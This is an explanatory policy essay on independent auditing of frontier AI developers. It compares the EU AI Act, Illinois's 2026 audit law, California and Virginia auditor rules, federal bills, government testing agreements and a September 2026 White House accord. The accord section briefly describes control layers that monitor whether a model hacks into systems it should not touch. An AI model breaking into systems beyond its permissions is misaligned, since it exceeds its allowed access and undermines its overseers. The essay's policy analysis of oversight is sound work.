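The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but does not require outsiders to do the testing. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own teams, and to give them appropriate access, time and resources. The code does not fix a level of access in the way Charnock and colleagues propose, so the developer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate.

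A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic, but it gives signatories less reason to search hard. Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators some access after release, and not to retaliate against those who respect certain limits. These promises cover part of what Longpre and colleagues asked for in their safe-harbour proposal.

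Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both companies must still comply with the AI Act. A developer can show that it meets the act's requirements by signing the code, and one that does not sign has to show it in some other way.

The act itself gives the Commission a stronger power, which it has been able to back with fines since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which means the company does not choose the examiner. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other means, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can use this power only when it lacks the information to judge compliance or is investigating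 a serious risk, so these evaluations respond to specific concerns rather than taking place every year.

### The Illinois audit law

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those two laws make developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents but do not require audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Companies that already give evaluators access have little to lose from a rule that also binds their competitors.

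The audit duty applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes risks from models that a company uses only internally. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls.

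The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and does not have to judge whether the framework is good. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous only if it can design a new biological weapon without human help, tests for that, and finds that the model cannot. The developer has followed its plan and should pass, even if biologists think the threshold is far too high. METR had a harder task in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, where it judged whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions.

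The act entitles auditors to see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published with redactions. However, the company can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and keeping material. These precautions are sensible for model weights, but if a company applied them to a thousand pages of meeting records, the auditor would have to work largely from memory.

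The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but cannot make the fee depend on the result. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, or an evaluator that receives free computing credits. The act also does not require developers to rotate auditors, so an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year.

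Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a short summary. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would threaten security or public safety or break another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself. The report must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

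The law does not clearly let the state see more of the report than the public can. The developer must give the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency the report "with redactions, upon request". Another clause shields any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have one sometimes. But the section on audits does not entitle officials to demand it. If officials see only the redacted version, nobody outside the company except the auditor can check whether a redaction protects a trade secret.

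A developer that has no audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, while a 6 per cent fine on the European scale would be $30 million. The act has no separate penalty for keeping documents from the auditor, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary access was not the audit the law requires.

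The timetable is also loose. From 1 January 2028, a company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the audit has no deadline, and the 30 days for publication begin only when the company receives the report. The duty to follow the framework that the auditor checks starts on the same day, so auditors will at first have very little conduct to examine. The public may not see a report until late 2028 or after.

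### California and Virginia

Two other states, California and Virginia, do not yet oblige frontier developers to have an audit, but they are trying to decide who may conduct one. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that took part in the legislative debates, describes the laws they enacted in 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Under SB 813, a California state agency is to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Under Virginia's HB 797, a legislative commission must study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

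Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing has hardly any. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend to. Auditors don't need to solve that problem to check whether a company ran the tests in its framework. But if a state asks them to certify that a model is safe, the tests won't be enough to support that conclusion.

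The California register could create problems for journalists and academics who test chatbots without the owner's consent if officials read "audit" broadly. They often call their work an audit, and many would have neither the money nor the desire to register. Limiting the term to people who sell audits to companies would avoid this.

The coalition also argues that reputation will keep auditors honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. This argument applies to firms with a large business to lose, but Andersen was such a firm and approved the accounts anyway. A check on Andersen's work before the collapse would have served Enron's investors better.

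### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires a third-party audit of frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

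The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors would fit these evaluators much better than it fits METR. The evaluators' salaries would not depend on the company, and a developer that refused to cooperate would be refusing its regulator. The evaluators might still come to rely on the company staff they work beside, and the government would have to compete with the companies for people who understand AI systems.

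Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, which is very unlikely, those measures would start in mid-2028, months after the Illinois duty begins.

A developer can meet some of the Illinois act's requirements by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated, but only if that rule includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A federal system based on government evaluators might not qualify, because they are not third parties retained by the developer.

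### Government testing agreements

The American and British governments already test frontier models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has its own arrangements with developers.

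A government institute chooses and pays its own testers, so a developer cannot choose a lenient one. It can also know things that private evaluators cannot, such as which weapons designs are secret. But it depends on the company for access to the model as much as METR does. Several companies agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit, but almost six months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Later that year, the institute did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

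In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for the federal government to spend up to a month examining the national security risks of the most advanced models before their release. Newsday reported that developers take part voluntarily. A month is longer than the few days some outside evaluators have had, though companies and officials could agree on a shorter period.

The public could not see how the framework worked. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it, and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The reasons for keeping weapons-test results secret hardly apply to the framework's terms. Without those terms, outsiders cannot know how long a model that went through the process was tested, or whether the testers could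 say no.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It asks developers for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch.
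2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts.

This is a reasonable design, similar to how banks check their own risk management. The fourth layer could help with a weakness of embedded evaluation, because an auditor stalled by managers could complain to someone above those managers. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

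Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow scope and get a favourable report. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Anthropic could probably name METR or Accenture as its evaluator, and outsiders would have no basis in the accord for preferring one to the other.

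The accord had no deadlines until December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by 31 December 2026 each of the six companies (it now listed SpaceX in place of xAI) would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to "monitor model safety", and announce how it planned to put controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

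The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. An auditor that starts early can help a company see which of its promises nobody could test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking partly its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai describes.

Hiring an auditor is also the easiest part of an audit to finish on time. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could sign a contract on 30 December, report success, and then spend 2027 negotiating what the auditor may see.

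Breaking the accord might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit that never happened would risk action by the agency. Proving that advertising a real but weak audit was deceptive would be much harder, because the companies promised so little about what an audit would include.

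### What a legal duty changes

When the law requires an audit, a company can no longer simply refuse one. From 2028, if the auditor of a large developer covered by the Illinois act withdrew, the developer would have no audit and could face a penalty. The threat to withdraw would therefore give the auditor some leverage, at least until the developer found a less demanding replacement.

The auditor still has to learn from the company which records exist. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety committee to review test results before staff use a new model. The auditor asks for the committee's minutes and receives them five weeks later. They show that the committee met on the right day. The auditor then asks for the results the members saw and the messages they exchanged. The company sends a two-page summary, says the messages are not reasonably necessary, and offers to let the auditor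 read a selection at its offices without taking notes. The company has refused very little, but the auditor still can't tell whether the committee studied the results.

A court could decide what was reasonably necessary, but probably too late for the report to be useful. Auditors can act sooner by publishing a dated list of what they asked for and what they got. The Digital Services Act requires them to explain any part they could not audit. The Illinois act requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, and does not prohibit the auditor from adding what the company withheld. A company would struggle to justify redacting a list of dates as a trade secret.

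Employees may know what the company left out. The Illinois act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the outside auditor. An engineer who tells the Attorney General about a missing test therefore has clearer protection under this act than one who tells the auditor, although other whistleblower laws might help. Legislators could fix this with a short amendment adding outside auditors to the list.

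Companies can also make their duties easier to meet by wording their frameworks vaguely. A promise of "appropriate testing before major releases" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of 20 days of outside testing, which is easy to check. The Illinois act may encourage vague wording, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. The auditor can criticise such wording, but the company does not have to change it as long as the framework covers the required subjects.

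A willing company can use the same clause to bind itself, because its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that evaluators like METR would choose their own questions, work inside the company and publish without a veto, its statutory auditor would have to check whether it had kept that promise, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it had not. Anthropic could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.
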